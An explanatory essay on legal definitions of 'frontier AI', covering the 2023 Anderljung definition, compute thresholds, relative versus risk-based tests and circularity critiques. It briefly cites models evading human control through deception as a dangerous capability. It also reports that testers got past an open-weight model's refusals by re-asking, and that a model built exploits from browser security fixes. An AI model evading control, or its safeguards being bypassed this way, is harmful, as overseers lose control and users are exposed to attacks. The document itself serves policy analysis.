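# Critiques of "frontier AI" as a regulatory term

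## The 2023 definition and what a legal definition must do

"Frontier AI" refers to the most capable general-purpose AI models, especially those that might be able to cause serious, large-scale harm. AI researchers were already using the phrase when *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart et al., 2023) proposed in July 2023 that governments regulate frontier models as a separate class. That November, 28 governments, including those of the United States and China, signed the Bletchley Declaration, which warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable of these models (Anderljung and Korinek, 2024). Company commitments and US state laws have since used the term.

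A law that applies only to some AI models needs a test for which ones. *Defining the scope of AI regulations* (Schuett, 2019) points out that people use the word "AI" for systems that play games, predict the structure of proteins and diagnose eye diseases, and that these carry very different risks. A statute usually names its target in one clause ("this law applies to frontier models") and defines that name in another. If the definition is bad, the law applies to the wrong models, even if the duties it imposes are sensible.

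Legislators and diplomats have got definitions wrong before, and *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance*, a review of the field's terminology, collects several cases. In the 1990s the United States restricted exports of "high-performance computers", initially setting the threshold at 195 million theoretical operations per second. Because chips kept getting faster, officials had to revise the number six times within a decade, and the controls did less and less to keep computing power from US adversaries. The Outer Space Treaty of the 1960s bans weapons of mass destruction "in orbit", but the Soviet Union then developed a system that could send nuclear weapons through space without, strictly, putting them in orbit. In both cases the drafters relied on a proxy, something easy to identify that stands in for what a rule is meant to control, and the proxy no longer matched that purpose.

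### The parts of the definition

Anderljung and colleagues define frontier AI models as "highly capable foundation models that could possess dangerous capabilities", meaning capabilities "sufficient to pose severe risks to public safety". The paper's introduction adds "global security" to public safety, and its appendix on legal definitions covers only models for which there is "good reason to believe" that they could have such capabilities. The appendix version is more defensible, because almost any large model "could" be dangerous if the word is read loosely enough, whereas a regulator can ask to see a good reason.

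The paper's 24 listed authors came from universities, think tanks such as the Centre for the Governance of AI and the Brookings Institution, and companies including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. Three of the six lead authors worked at OpenAI or Google DeepMind. The group wanted the definition to trigger safety standards, duties to register and report to a regulator, and possibly a requirement for a licence to deploy or even develop a model. They reserved licensing for the highest-risk activities and thought it might be excessive for the models of 2023.

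"Highly capable" is the vaguest part of the definition because it has no score or benchmark attached. A footnote describes frontier systems as a narrower class within general-purpose AI, with "relatively advanced and novel" capabilities, which suggests a comparison with other models more than a fixed level of ability. Some of the paper's authors would have preferred to base the whole definition on that comparison.

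"Frontier AI Regulation" follows Rishi Bommasani and colleagues in defining a foundation model as one trained on broad data that can be adapted to a wide range of tasks. Large language models, which learn from huge collections of text and computer code, are the standard example. A model that only generates music is too narrow to qualify. The paper accepts that its definition of frontier AI therefore excludes narrow models even when they are plainly dangerous. It cites a drug-discovery system that researchers set to look for toxic molecules, which produced more than 40,000 candidates, including known chemical weapons. The reasoning is that the builder of such a model intends or at least foresees the harm, so existing law, or a targeted amendment, can deal with the builder. The definition does include a foundation model that someone could fine-tune (train further on specialised data) into an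 equally dangerous tool.

Dangerous capabilities are abilities that could cause severe harm to public safety. Toby Shevlane and colleagues had already argued, in *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (2023), that developers must test their models for them. Anderljung and colleagues have in mind significant physical harm, or the disruption of key functions of society on a global scale, whether through misuse or by accident. They give four examples:

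- allowing a non-expert to design and synthesise new biological or chemical weapons;
- producing and spreading highly persuasive disinformation, tailored to individuals, with minimal instruction from the user;
- offensive cyber capabilities without precedent, which could cause catastrophic harm;
- evading human control by means of deception and obfuscation.

They do not claim to know where "sufficiently dangerous" begins, but their examples are clear at the extremes. A chatbot that answers elementary-school biology questions poses no severe risk, while an assistant that can design a pathogen capable of causing a COVID-level pandemic, and order its manufacture by itself, does. Most hard cases will resemble their middle example, an assistant that helps create vaccines but can also, without safeguards, predict which variants of a pathogen would escape them.

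How dangerous a model is also depends on the world outside it. Under the 2023 definition, a capability is dangerous only if access to the model significantly raises the risk of harm above what people could already do without it. If instructions for a weapon are already easy to find, a model that repeats them adds little risk. Better defences also lower the risk, so a model could in principle stop meeting the definition without anyone changing it.

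### Why "could" and not "do"

The most important word in the definition is "could," which the authors defend on practical grounds. Many of the duties they propose apply before anyone knows whether a model is dangerous. A developer would assess the risks before training, protect the model against theft while it exists only on the company's own machines, and test it before release. A rule limited to models with proven dangerous capabilities would take effect too late for most of these steps to be useful.

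Testing does not remove the difficulty, because abilities can go unnoticed for a long time. Anderljung and Korinek give the example of OpenAI's GPT-3, which researchers had wide access to for nine months before anyone discovered how well it responded when asked to think step by step. Users can also add abilities after release by fine-tuning a model or connecting it to outside tools.

The 2023 definition also used "could" rather than "do" because *Frontier AI Regulation* held that no foundation model then in use had dangerous capabilities of the severity it meant. A definition that used "do" would therefore have covered no existing model. The paper advised regulators to assume that the next generation of leading models could have such capabilities.

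It would now be hard to maintain that the class of models with dangerous capabilities is empty. According to InfoQ's *GPT-6 Astra Is the First Model OpenAI Classifies as Critical for Cybersecurity* (2026), the model found previously unknown vulnerabilities in a browser and an operating system kernel during expert-led testing, and built working exploits for them. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) reports that both GPT-6.2 models OpenAI launched in November also have the Critical rating, along with a High rating for biological and chemical capabilities. These ratings are on OpenAI's own scale, and a Critical rating does not automatically meet the 2023 standard of severe risk to public safety.

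For biological weapons, the evidence more often suggests only that a model could be dangerous. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) records that several developers released models with additional safeguards because they could not rule out that the models might help novices develop such weapons. The developers acted on a possibility they could not exclude, and the 2023 paper proposes that the law do the same. Someone must then judge how likely the danger is before anyone can tell whether the rules apply, a drawback the paper acknowledges.

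### The tests for a legal definition

Anderljung and colleagues describe their 2023 definition as "lacking in sufficient precision to be used for regulatory purposes". In the appendix, they consider several ways to make it more precise, including a regulator's list of dangerous capabilities, a fixed amount of computation, and a comparison with models already shown to be safe. They conclude that "none of the approaches we describe here seem fully satisfying", but remain optimistic that a precise enough definition is possible. Criticizing the 2023 wording only for being vague therefore repeats what they conceded. The criticism has more force against a legislature that adopts the term without making it more precise.

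The appendix also lists seven requirements for a good legal definition. Six come from Schuett, one of the 2023 paper's 24 authors, who traced each to a principle of EU or US law or to good legislative practice. The paper adds the seventh.

| Test | What it requires | Basis |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Not over-inclusive | The definition leaves out cases that need no regulation, given the aim of the law | Proportionality |
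| Not under-inclusive | It takes in the cases that do need regulation | Effectiveness |
| Precise | One can determine clearly whether a particular case falls under it | Legal certainty; the US vagueness doctrine |
| Understandable | People without expert knowledge can, at least in principle, apply it | Legal certainty; the US vagueness doctrine |
| Practicable | Deciding a case takes little effort and uses information that is typically available | Good legislative practice |
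| Flexible | It can accommodate technical progress | Good legislative practice |
| Decidable ex ante | One can tell before a model is developed whether the rules will cover it | Added by Anderljung and colleagues for frontier AI |

The tests differ in legal weight. A regulation that violates proportionality or legal certainty can be void, depending on the jurisdiction, and the US Supreme Court held in 1926 that a statute fails due process if people of "common intelligence must necessarily guess at its meaning". Courts have less reason to strike down a definition that is merely inflexible, though the legislature has to keep amending it.

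Schuett found that existing definitions of "AI" are over-inclusive, under-inclusive and imprecise, and that flexibility is the only requirement on this list they clearly meet. He recommended dropping the term from the scope of laws and instead naming the risks by specifying the technical approaches, applications and capabilities that cause them. The "dangerous capabilities" in the 2023 definition are close to what he recommended.

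No definition is likely to do well on all seven tests, because some of them conflict. The export rule of the 1990s was precise and practicable but inflexible. "Highly capable" will never go out of date, but nobody can say exactly what it covers. The need to decide ex ante makes a good definition even harder to write. A regulator can test a finished model, but can judge a planned one only by its data, algorithms and amount of computation, and the authors acknowledge that there was no rigorous method for predicting from these whether a model would be dangerous. They therefore expect any definition to be over-inclusive, and they want clear exemptions for models with no reasonable probability of danger, so that small and academic developers know whether the rules apply to them.

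### Training compute and compute thresholds

*Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) recommends that each element of a legal definition correspond to something observable or documentable. Lawmakers have used the amount of computation that goes into a model in their definitions largely because, unlike a possible future capability, it can be observed and documented.

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations that computers perform to train a model. It is usually measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each a single arithmetic step such as a multiplication. This total differs from a chip's speed, which is measured in operations per second. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, give the example of one Nvidia A100, a chip widely used for AI, which can perform 312 trillion operations per second. Running at that rate for a week, it completes about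 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP. A developer would need roughly 530,000 of these chips, all running at full speed, to reach 10^26 FLOP in a week.

A compute threshold is a fixed amount of training compute above which a legal duty applies. In 2023, Anderljung and colleagues mentioned 10^26 FLOP as one option and estimated that the computation alone would cost around 100 million dollars or more. President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, used the same threshold for its reporting duties. The EU's AI Act uses a threshold one-tenth as high, presuming that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" once its training compute passes 10^25 FLOP.

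A compute threshold of this kind does well on precision and practicability. Because developers plan their computation in advance, it can also be applied ex ante. It is less clear that it picks out the dangerous models. Heim and Koessler call it an imperfect proxy for risk and defend it only as an initial filter for finding models that deserve a closer look. Anderljung and Korinek write that compute is a proxy for capability, which "in turn is only a proxy of the risk".

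### The objections

Critics make five main objections to "frontier AI" as a regulatory term. First, it combines two ideas, being among the most advanced models and being dangerous, which may not apply to the same models. Second, it is circular, since a developer must assess a model's danger to find out whether the rules that demand the assessment apply. Third, the models it refers to change as the technology improves, while the numbers in statutes stay the same. Fourth, it leaves unclear which firms are covered. Fifth, critics say its promoters coined it to steer regulation toward speculative risks.

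## Most advanced or most dangerous: two meanings in one term

"Frontier AI" can mean the most advanced models of the day or models dangerous enough to need special rules. Toner and Fist (2023) drew this distinction in *Regulating the AI Frontier*, after a summer of workshops on how a law might define the term. Helen Toner worked at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a think tank at Georgetown University, and sat on OpenAI's board. Timothy Fist had co-written, with 23 others, the paper that proposed the 2023 definition.

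A relative definition picks out models by comparing them with other models, so a model can drop out of the class without changing if somebody releases better ones. A risk-based definition picks out models by the harm they could do. A dangerous model therefore stays in the class even after others overtake it, unless society's defences improve. Toner and Fist count the definition by Anderljung and colleagues as risk-based. They remark that it "does not match the commonsense usage" of "frontier", because the class would eventually include models far behind the state of the art.

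This ambiguity can matter legally. *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance* points out that courts in many jurisdictions read legal terms by their ordinary meaning, which may differ from the one experts have in mind. A statute can mostly avoid the problem by defining "frontier model" explicitly, but if a contract or a company's promise leaves the term undefined, a judge who went by ordinary usage would probably take it to mean the most advanced models. The terminology also confuses the public. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) reports that people who submitted comments had trouble distinguishing frontier AI, foundation models and artificial general intelligence.

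### The definitions in use

The two meanings appeared in print within two months of each other, in papers that share seven authors. *Model evaluation for extreme risks*, from May 2023, defines a frontier model as one that comes close to, or exceeds, the average capabilities of the most capable existing models and differs from other models in scale, design or mix of abilities. The paper describes such models as uniquely risky, but as a reason to focus on them, not as part of the definition. In July, Anderljung and colleagues made risk part of the definition.

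Most later definitions returned to comparing models with the most advanced ones. The UK government's guidance for the Bletchley summit, *AI Safety Summit* (2023), defines frontier AI as highly capable general-purpose models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models". The companies that signed the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) accepted almost the same wording, but it covers systems as well as models and omits "today's". The omission helps because a lawyer could otherwise argue that "today" meant October 2023, and a great many models would now meet that standard.

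Taken literally, "match or exceed" excludes even a model slightly worse than the best one. Toner and Fist contrast a "thin" frontier, which contains only models with unprecedented capabilities or scale, with a "thicker" one that also includes models somewhat behind. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded in 2023, uses a thick frontier for its membership rules. A general-purpose model qualifies if it outperforms every other model that has been widely deployed for at least 12 months, on either ordinary benchmarks or assessments of high-risk capabilities. The Forum made the test broad so that more organisations could contribute to its work.

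Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) use a similar cut-off in *Frontier AI Auditing*, which proposes independent audits of AI companies. Four of the 2023 authors, including Anderljung, also co-wrote this paper, though it warns that authorship does not mean endorsement of every claim. The newest definition comes from Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026) in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, a report for the World Internet Conference. They reject any fixed number for parameters or training compute and let the boundary move with the technology and with the tools and permissions people give a model.

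| Source | Date | What counts as frontier AI | Type |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *Model evaluation for extreme risks* | May 2023 | Models near or above the average of the most capable ones, and different from other models | Relative |
| Anderljung and colleagues | July 2023 | Highly capable foundation models that could pose severe risks to public safety | Risk-based |
| UK government | October 2023 | General-purpose models that match or exceed today's most advanced | Relative |
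| *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* | 2024 | General-purpose models or systems that match or exceed the most advanced | Relative |
| Frontier Model Forum | Undated | General-purpose models that outperform all others in wide deployment for at least 12 months | Relative |
| Brundage and colleagues | January 2026 | General-purpose models and systems no more than a year behind the state of the art | Relative |
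| Qiao and colleagues | November 2026 | Models at the frontier of capability in general or specialised domains, and systems built on them | Relative |

Only one of the seven is risk-based, although danger is the motive behind most of them. The UK government said it chose the subject of its summit because of the risks, but it then defined that subject by rank. Critics object that the term joins two ideas, using danger to justify a rule and a ranking to decide who has to follow it. The ambiguity remained in November 2026, when *A Frugal AI Framework for India* (Ravindran, Venkataraghavan and colleagues, 2026) still found "no single agreed definition" and listed separate ones based on relative capability, risk and training compute.

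### A model six months behind the leaders

The choice of definition matters most for a model that is good but not the best. GLM-5.3, from the Chinese developer Z.ai, was one such model in October 2026. According to *Open-weight models*, a page by the research group Epoch AI, it was then the top open-weight model (one that anyone can download and modify) on Epoch's index of hacking ability. Its score matched that of the leading closed models (those whose developers keep the parameters private) six to seven months earlier.

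Under the UK wording, GLM-5.3 is not frontier AI, because a model half a year behind the leaders does not match them. But the answer could change depending on the benchmark. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding known vulnerabilities, and beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. It trailed both on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can develop working exploits. A relative definition needs a rule about which tests count and how much, and the UK guidance has none. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* concedes in a footnote that averaging capabilities would take many judgement calls.

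GLM-5.3 probably meets the Forum's test, at least on hacking ability. The test compares it with models that have been widely deployed for at least 12 months, and it matches leading models that are only six or seven months old. In about another five or six months, a closed model of equal ability would reach the 12-month mark, and GLM-5.3 would no longer qualify because it would not outperform every model in the comparison group. It would still be just as good at hacking, and people would still have their copies of it.

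Anderljung and colleagues look beyond a model's rank and ask whether there is good reason to believe it could pose severe risks to public safety. There is some evidence that GLM-5.3 could. Epoch AI found that the model could turn security fixes for the Firefox browser that were public but had not yet reached users into working one-click exploits. It did this for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each.

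Open release adds to the danger. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, explains why. The developer of a closed model can monitor its use, ban users, improve the safeguards or withdraw the model. An open release permanently removes these options, and users can often remove the refusals the model learned in training. When the institute tested two earlier open-weight models, one occasionally refused a task, and the testers got past these refusals by asking again. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* (2026) reports that GLM-5.2, the predecessor of GLM-5.3, refused none of the offensive hacking or dual-use biology tasks that the nonprofit SaferAI set it.

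It is less clear that this amounts to "severe" risk. The 2023 paper's example of a dangerous cyber capability is one that is unprecedented and could cause catastrophic harm, and a model behind the leaders is not unprecedented. But the paper also considers how much access to the model adds to what people could already do, and a model without working safeguards may add a lot for an attacker whom the closed developers would block. GLM-5.3 is therefore at least a plausible member of the risk-based class. The UK wording excludes it, the Forum's test includes it for perhaps half a year, and the 2023 definition may cover it until defences catch up.

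In July 2026 AISI estimated that open-weight models were four to seven months behind closed ones, down from six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 performed like closed models released four months before it. But on long simulated attacks, including a 32-step intrusion into a corporate network that would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got only as far as a model released almost seven months earlier. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, nevertheless judged GLM-5.2 "significantly less capable" at hacking than the strongest closed US models.

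These findings are compatible, because a few months can mean a large difference in ability when the leaders are improving fast. For the same reason, a model can be far weaker than the best and still pass a 12-month test when progress is fast. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that very few systems would remain in scope if progress slowed sharply. If progress stopped completely, the Forum's wording would eventually cover only the best model, even if the second-best were almost as capable and just as dangerous.

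### When the most advanced model is harmless

A relative definition always covers the leading model, even if it could not hurt anyone. The situation was similar in mid-2023, when Anderljung and colleagues thought no model in use was dangerous enough to meet their standard. Whether covering such a model is a mistake depends on what the law requires of its developer.

Toner and Fist thought the relative definition was more feasible, and the duties they proposed were modest. Developers would register their most advanced models and give the government information about training compute, data, test results and security. If a model turned out to be harmless, its developer would only have had to file some paperwork, and officials would have learned something. A licence requirement would be much harder to justify for a model whose only distinction is that it scores higher than its rivals. Toner and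 Fist considered licences and mandatory testing premature, partly because there was no agreed set of tests. The 2023 definition, by contrast, had to work both for gathering information about models and for restricting them.

There is also a good argument that novelty is itself a reason for caution. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* argues that more capable models succeed at more tasks, which creates more opportunities for harm, and that researchers understand novel models less well. Some of the July paper's authors would have preferred to define frontier development as work that aims at novel and broad capabilities. They suggested identifying it by looking for models trained with more compute than any already in use. A regulator could then decide whether the rules applied without first judging how dangerous a model was.

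This argument is convincing for a model that nobody has examined yet. It gets weaker once thorough tests have found nothing dangerous, because under a relative definition the model stays regulated until competitors overtake it. In the appendix to their paper, Anderljung and colleagues sketch a hybrid definition that could avoid this problem by applying the rules only to models that exceed the most capable ones already shown to lack dangerous capabilities. A leading model that passed its tests would leave the class and become the new reference point. GLM-5.3 would be in the class as long as it was more capable than the reference model, regardless of how capable the leading models were.

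The paper describes a serious practical problem with the hybrid. A planned model may use less compute than the reference model but have a better algorithm or better data, so the regulator would struggle to tell in advance which will be more capable. The information needed to decide may also be commercially sensitive. Still, the hybrid covers both a leading model that is harmless and a less advanced model that is dangerous, while neither of the simpler definitions covers both.

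### Dangerous models that are too narrow to count

Suppose a model can only predict which mutations would make a virus more virulent. It is not general-purpose, so it falls outside the UK definition, the Seoul commitments and the Forum's test. It is not a foundation model either, so the 2023 definition excludes it, however dangerous it is. Of the definitions in the table, the one by Qiao and colleagues most clearly includes it, provided the model is among the best in its field.

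Anderljung and colleagues justify the exclusion by arguing that the builder of such a model intends or at least foresees the harm, which makes it much easier to impose liability. This reasoning works for someone who deliberately trains a model to maximise virulence, but less well for their own example, the drug-discovery system, where the harmful goal came from the researchers who redirected it. Developers of biological models mostly want medicines and vaccines. If one of them publishes a useful model and a stranger misuses it, the developer's intentions were no worse than those of a company that releases a chatbot.

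Liability also tends to come too late. The same authors write that they want to regulate only models whose harms could be so serious that "ex post remedies will be insufficient". A lawsuit after a pandemic would be insufficient whether the pathogen came from a narrow model or a general one. However, they mention existing regulators as well as existing laws and call it urgent to close any gaps, which is a reasonable position if somebody does close them.

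Another tension is that the paper argues for treating frontier models separately partly because they spread quickly, but two of its five examples of AI spreading are narrow models. StyleGAN generates realistic pictures of faces, and AlphaFold 2 predicts the structure of proteins. Other researchers matched AlphaFold 2 with an openly available model about two years after its announcement.

A better reason for the exclusion is that foundation models can acquire dangerous abilities that nobody sought. The developer of a virulence predictor knows roughly what it predicts, so requiring a broad search for unexpected abilities is less useful, and lawmakers can name the dangerous function directly. This is a reason to write separate rules for narrow models. Toner and Fist similarly thought that advanced successors to AlphaFold could pose serious risks that governments would need to manage, though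 perhaps not within the same regulatory structure.

Separate rules for general and narrow models will be awkward to apply when the two are used together. The UK government kept some dangerous narrow systems out of its definition of frontier AI but included them in the scope of its summit, partly because a general model might use a narrow one as a tool. The boundary between the two kinds is also vague. Anderljung and colleagues admit that breadth, whether of training data or of uses, may be too unclear a concept for a legal definition. A model trained on the genes of thousands of species and adaptable to dozens of laboratory tasks could count as either general or narrow.

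Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that their definition leaves out narrow systems with dangerous capabilities. They suggest that a rule could set several thresholds, one for general capability and others for particular risks, and apply to any system that crosses at least one. *What term to use for AI in different policy contexts?* (2023), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, noted that the July definition gave "frontier" a different meaning from the usual one. Another option is to use two terms. A specialist quoted in the post kept "frontier AI" for the comparatively advanced models and used "high-risk systems" for the dangerous ones, but warned that the two groups would not match perfectly.

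### Whether the two classes still coincide

In 2023 the mismatch between the two definitions made little practical difference. No model yet met the risk-based definition, and the first to do so seemed likely to come from the leading developers, so a regulator using either definition would have watched the same few companies. Anderljung and colleagues relied on this overlap when they suggested looking for potentially dangerous models among those that advance the state of the art. They also expected the overlap to end, writing that once dangerous systems existed, it would be possible to identify training runs likely to produce the same capabilities without reaching state-of-the-art performance.

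This has now happened with hacking. The leaders plausibly still belong to both classes, since they score higher than GLM-5.3 on Epoch's index of hacking ability. The real difficulty for a relative definition in 2023 was that a leading model might be harmless, but that is now mostly hypothetical, and the difficulty in 2026 is that a model behind the leaders can be dangerous. A definition limited to models that match the best one excludes GLM-5.3, and the 12-month tests will stop covering it while it can still do damage.

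One could reply that a model's danger depends partly on how well defenders have prepared for it. AISI describes the lag between closed and open-weight models as preparation time, in which defenders with access to the best closed models can act before the same abilities spread without safeguards. If they use that time well, an open-weight model that arrives six months later will find fewer weaknesses to exploit, and regulators can reasonably worry about it less. This is probably the best argument for ignoring models behind the leaders, but Epoch's Firefox experiment shows its limits. Defenders had already written fixes, which gave the model what it needed to attack users who had not yet received them.

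The argument is even weaker for biological weapons, because six months is very little time to prepare a population for a new pathogen. There is also less evidence about the gap in biological abilities. AISI tested only hacking and warns against drawing conclusions about other abilities, but The Next Web reports that SaferAI found GLM-5.2 only a few months behind two leading closed models on biological tasks as well. A risk-based definition could cover such a model for as long as it remained dangerous, but someone would first have to assess the danger.

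## The charge of circularity

One can call the 2023 definition circular for three reasons. First, much of what frontier AI rules would require is an assessment of danger, which is awkward if the rules apply only to models that someone already considers possibly dangerous. Second, if frontier models are by definition the ones that could do severe harm, the claim that they need regulation may look impossible to refute. Third, since no test proves that a model lacks an ability, a rule about what models "could" do may cover nearly all of them.

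Critics call the risk-based definition by Anderljung and colleagues circular. A purely relative definition avoids this problem, because one can rank models without deciding whether any of them is dangerous.

### Whether the definition assumes its conclusion

The 2023 definition of a frontier model excludes any model that could not pose severe risks to public safety. If someone argues that frontier models need regulation because they could pose such risks, no counterexample to that premise is possible. This objection is a reconstruction from the paper's wording. Toner and Fist discuss the definition and its drawbacks but do not raise it.

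The definition still leaves open whether any model fits it. In 2023 the authors thought no deployed model did, and their main uncertainties included how dangerous foundation models would become, and how soon. If progress had stopped that summer, no model would have fit the definition, and the claim that frontier models need regulation would have been true but useless to a legislature.

The authors argued from evidence that the class would not stay empty. Language models had suddenly become able to do modular arithmetic, unscramble words and answer questions in Farsi as developers made them larger. None of these abilities is dangerous, but the authors inferred that dangerous ones could arrive just as unexpectedly. That inference is open to dispute, and other researchers argued that the sudden jumps mostly came from scoring methods, such as giving no credit for nearly correct answers. The authors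 replied in an appendix that all-or-nothing scores are often the ones that matter.

The definition also leaves open whether regulation would help. Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the AI research and teaching group fast.ai, replied to the paper in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023). He argues that if AI became the most powerful technology in history, licensing its development would make things worse, because only a few companies would have full access to the models. He may be wrong, but he does not contradict himself, as he would if the definition alone proved the need for regulation.

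A real fallacy occurs when someone changes definitions partway through an argument. For example, someone might argue that a company's new model is frontier AI because it tops the benchmarks, that frontier AI could by definition cause severe harm, and that the new model could therefore cause severe harm. The first step uses the relative definition and the second uses the risk-based one. The UK government's summit guidance mixes the two, which makes this mistake easier to make. Anderljung and colleagues also move from "state of the art" to "possibly dangerous", but they openly present this as a prudent assumption and give reasons for it.

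### Where the procedure loops

"Frontier AI Regulation" concedes the procedural version of the charge in its section on uncertainties and limitations. The most notable downside of its definition, it says, is that someone must estimate how likely a model is to have dangerous capabilities before anyone can decide whether the rules cover it, which "may be difficult to do". The authors accepted this downside because they wanted a clear link between the scope of the rules and their purpose of protecting public safety.

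Suppose a company plans to train a large language model with 5 × 10^25 FLOP and a new training method. Its lawyers want to know whether rules that use the 2023 definition will apply.

1. The lawyers start with the easy parts. The company will train the model on broad data and adapt it to many tasks, so it is a foundation model, and it will probably count as highly capable.
2. They then ask whether there is good reason to believe that the model could have dangerous capabilities. Nobody can test a model that does not exist yet. The engineers could train small versions and extrapolate, but the 2023 paper lists such experiments among the safety standards for frontier models. The company has to do them only if the rules already apply.
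3. Having no evidence of danger, the company decides that the rules do not apply and starts training. The paper also proposes tests on copies saved partway through training and on the finished model. The company skips these for the same reason.
4. The finished model has a clean record because nobody has looked for anything dangerous. This is where the loop closes. Without tests the company has no good reason to suspect the model, and without a good reason it has no duty to test.
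5. The company releases the model, and users discover that it is very good at designing toxins. Now the rules clearly apply, but it is too late for any of the steps that should have come before release.

If the lawyers had assumed at step 2 that the model might be dangerous, the company would have run the tests and found the problem. The definition is consistent with both outcomes. It is not contradictory, because having good reason to suspect that a model is dangerous takes less evidence than finding that it is. A doctor can likewise order a biopsy without knowing whether a lump is malignant. But the definition has no rule for how much suspicion is enough or where it should come from. The authors write that they "do not have a definite recommendation" on which planned models might turn out dangerous.

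This gap matters because the developer fills it. A law that used the 2023 wording unchanged would reward companies for not testing their models, since a careful company that tests voluntarily may find a reason to be regulated, while a careless competitor that doesn't test stays free of the rules.

### A cheap screen before the full test

The circularity disappears if the duty to test depends on something other than danger, usually training compute, which the company knows from its own plans. The hypothetical company would be exempt under a threshold of 10^26 FLOP but would have to evaluate its model under the EU's threshold of 10^25. Its lawyers could determine which rule applies without assessing the risk from toxins.

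The results of the evaluation then determine what happens to the model. Anderljung and colleagues sketch four outcomes:

- If severe risk is extremely unlikely, even allowing for improvements that users might make later, the frontier rules add no restrictions on release.
- If the tests find no severe risk but leave notable uncertainty, the developer limits who can receive the model's parameters and watches for new evidence.
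- If some uses are dangerous and others are safe, the developer adds safeguards, such as checking customers' identities or restricting fine-tuning.
- If the developer cannot reduce a severe risk with enough confidence, it does not release the model, protects it from theft and considers deleting it.

When a compute threshold only determines which models must be tested, exceeding it does not imply that a model is dangerous. A developer whose model turns out to be harmless has paid for some tests and can then release it. The drawback is that dangerous models below the threshold are not tested, and how often this happens depends on how well compute predicts danger.

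Toner and Fist describe a variant in which the law covers many developers and lets them exempt themselves. They compare it to the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, a US law that exposes many online companies to liability for their users' copyright violations but protects those that act responsibly, for example by removing material when the owner complains. An AI developer might earn its exemption by showing test results. This reverses the bad incentive in the 2023 wording, because a company that does not look for dangerous capabilities remains covered. However, many developers of obviously harmless models would face some paperwork unless the law also exempted small models outright.

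### The two definitions in Executive Order 14110

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, issued in October 2023 and since revoked, kept a definition based on danger but did not ask companies to apply it. The order used the term "dual-use foundation model" for roughly what others call a frontier model. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”*, a paper from the Institute for Law & AI written while the order was in force, compares the order's two definitions.

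The order's broad definition covered models that had at least tens of billions of parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), were trained on broad data, and worked in a wide range of contexts. They also had to perform at a high level on tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy, or public health or safety. The order's examples, which resembled those in the 2023 paper, were helping non-experts obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, automating powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control by deception. A model counted even if its developer had added safeguards to stop users from using these abilities.

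The order also covered a model that "could be easily modified to exhibit" such performance. This "could" refers to changes people can make to a model, such as fine-tuning. The "could" in the 2023 definition is broader because it also covers abilities that a model might already have without anyone knowing.

Companies had to report to the government if they were developing a dual-use foundation model or showed an intent to develop one. Since a company with only an intention has nothing to test, the order told the Department of Commerce to set technical conditions for reporting and to update them regularly. Until it did, whether a company had to report a model depended only on whether training used more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if the training data consisted mainly of biological sequences.

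The broad definition gave Commerce a purpose to keep in mind when choosing the conditions, and the compute threshold let companies tell whether they had to report a model. But a model could meet one and not the other. If the imaginary company's model, at 5 × 10^25 FLOP, could help a novice make a nerve agent, it would have met the broad definition, but the company would not have had to report it until Commerce changed the conditions.

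*Legal Considerations* puts the most capable models of its time at 5 × 10^25 FLOP or less, so the general threshold would initially have covered only models larger than any that existed. Such a threshold makes more sense for learning about models that nobody has examined than for finding dangerous ones.

### Comparison with a model already shown to be safe

The hybrid definition from the 2023 appendix also avoids the circularity. It covers only models more capable than the best one already shown to be safe, so it depends on tests of a different model. The reasoning is that if a strong model cannot help anyone build a weapon, a weaker one probably cannot either. The imaginary company would only have to ask whether its model will outperform the one already shown to be safe.

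Anderljung and colleagues like that this definition would update quickly, but they warn that a comparison made in advance can mislead. Suppose the reference model used 8 × 10^25 FLOP and the planned model will use less compute and a smaller dataset. The planned model looks weaker, but its new training method might more than make up for the difference. The authors conclude that a new model may be risky simply because it is different, unless the regulator can tell trivial differences from dangerous ones. Officials would need details of algorithms and data to do this, and the authors expect those details to be hard to interpret.

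The comparison also assumes that danger rises with general ability. A model that trails the reference model on most tasks could still surpass it in virology if its developer trained it on much more biological data. Users might also make the reference model itself dangerous by fine-tuning it or connecting it to new tools, and the exemption for every weaker model would then no longer be justified.

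The authors expected this approach to narrow the regulated class over time, as regulators learned which models were dangerous. That would happen if one leading model after another passed its tests and became the new reference. If leading models start to fail, the reference remains the last one that passed, and more developers overtake it every year. Leading models could now start to fail on hacking, given what the best ones can do. Regulating more developers might be the right result, since all of them would be building models more capable than any known to be safe. But a legislature should not choose this definition hoping it will keep the number of regulated companies small.

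### Rules for what regulators do not yet know

Another option is to base the test on what regulators do not know. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* calls this an "epistemic element" and cites as a precedent the Toxic Substances Control Act, a US law on industrial chemicals. Under the Act, a company needs permission to manufacture a "new chemical substance". The Environmental Protection Agency keeps a list of substances that companies make or have made in the United States, and anything not on the list is new. A manufacturer can therefore find out whether it needs permission without knowing whether its chemical is toxic.

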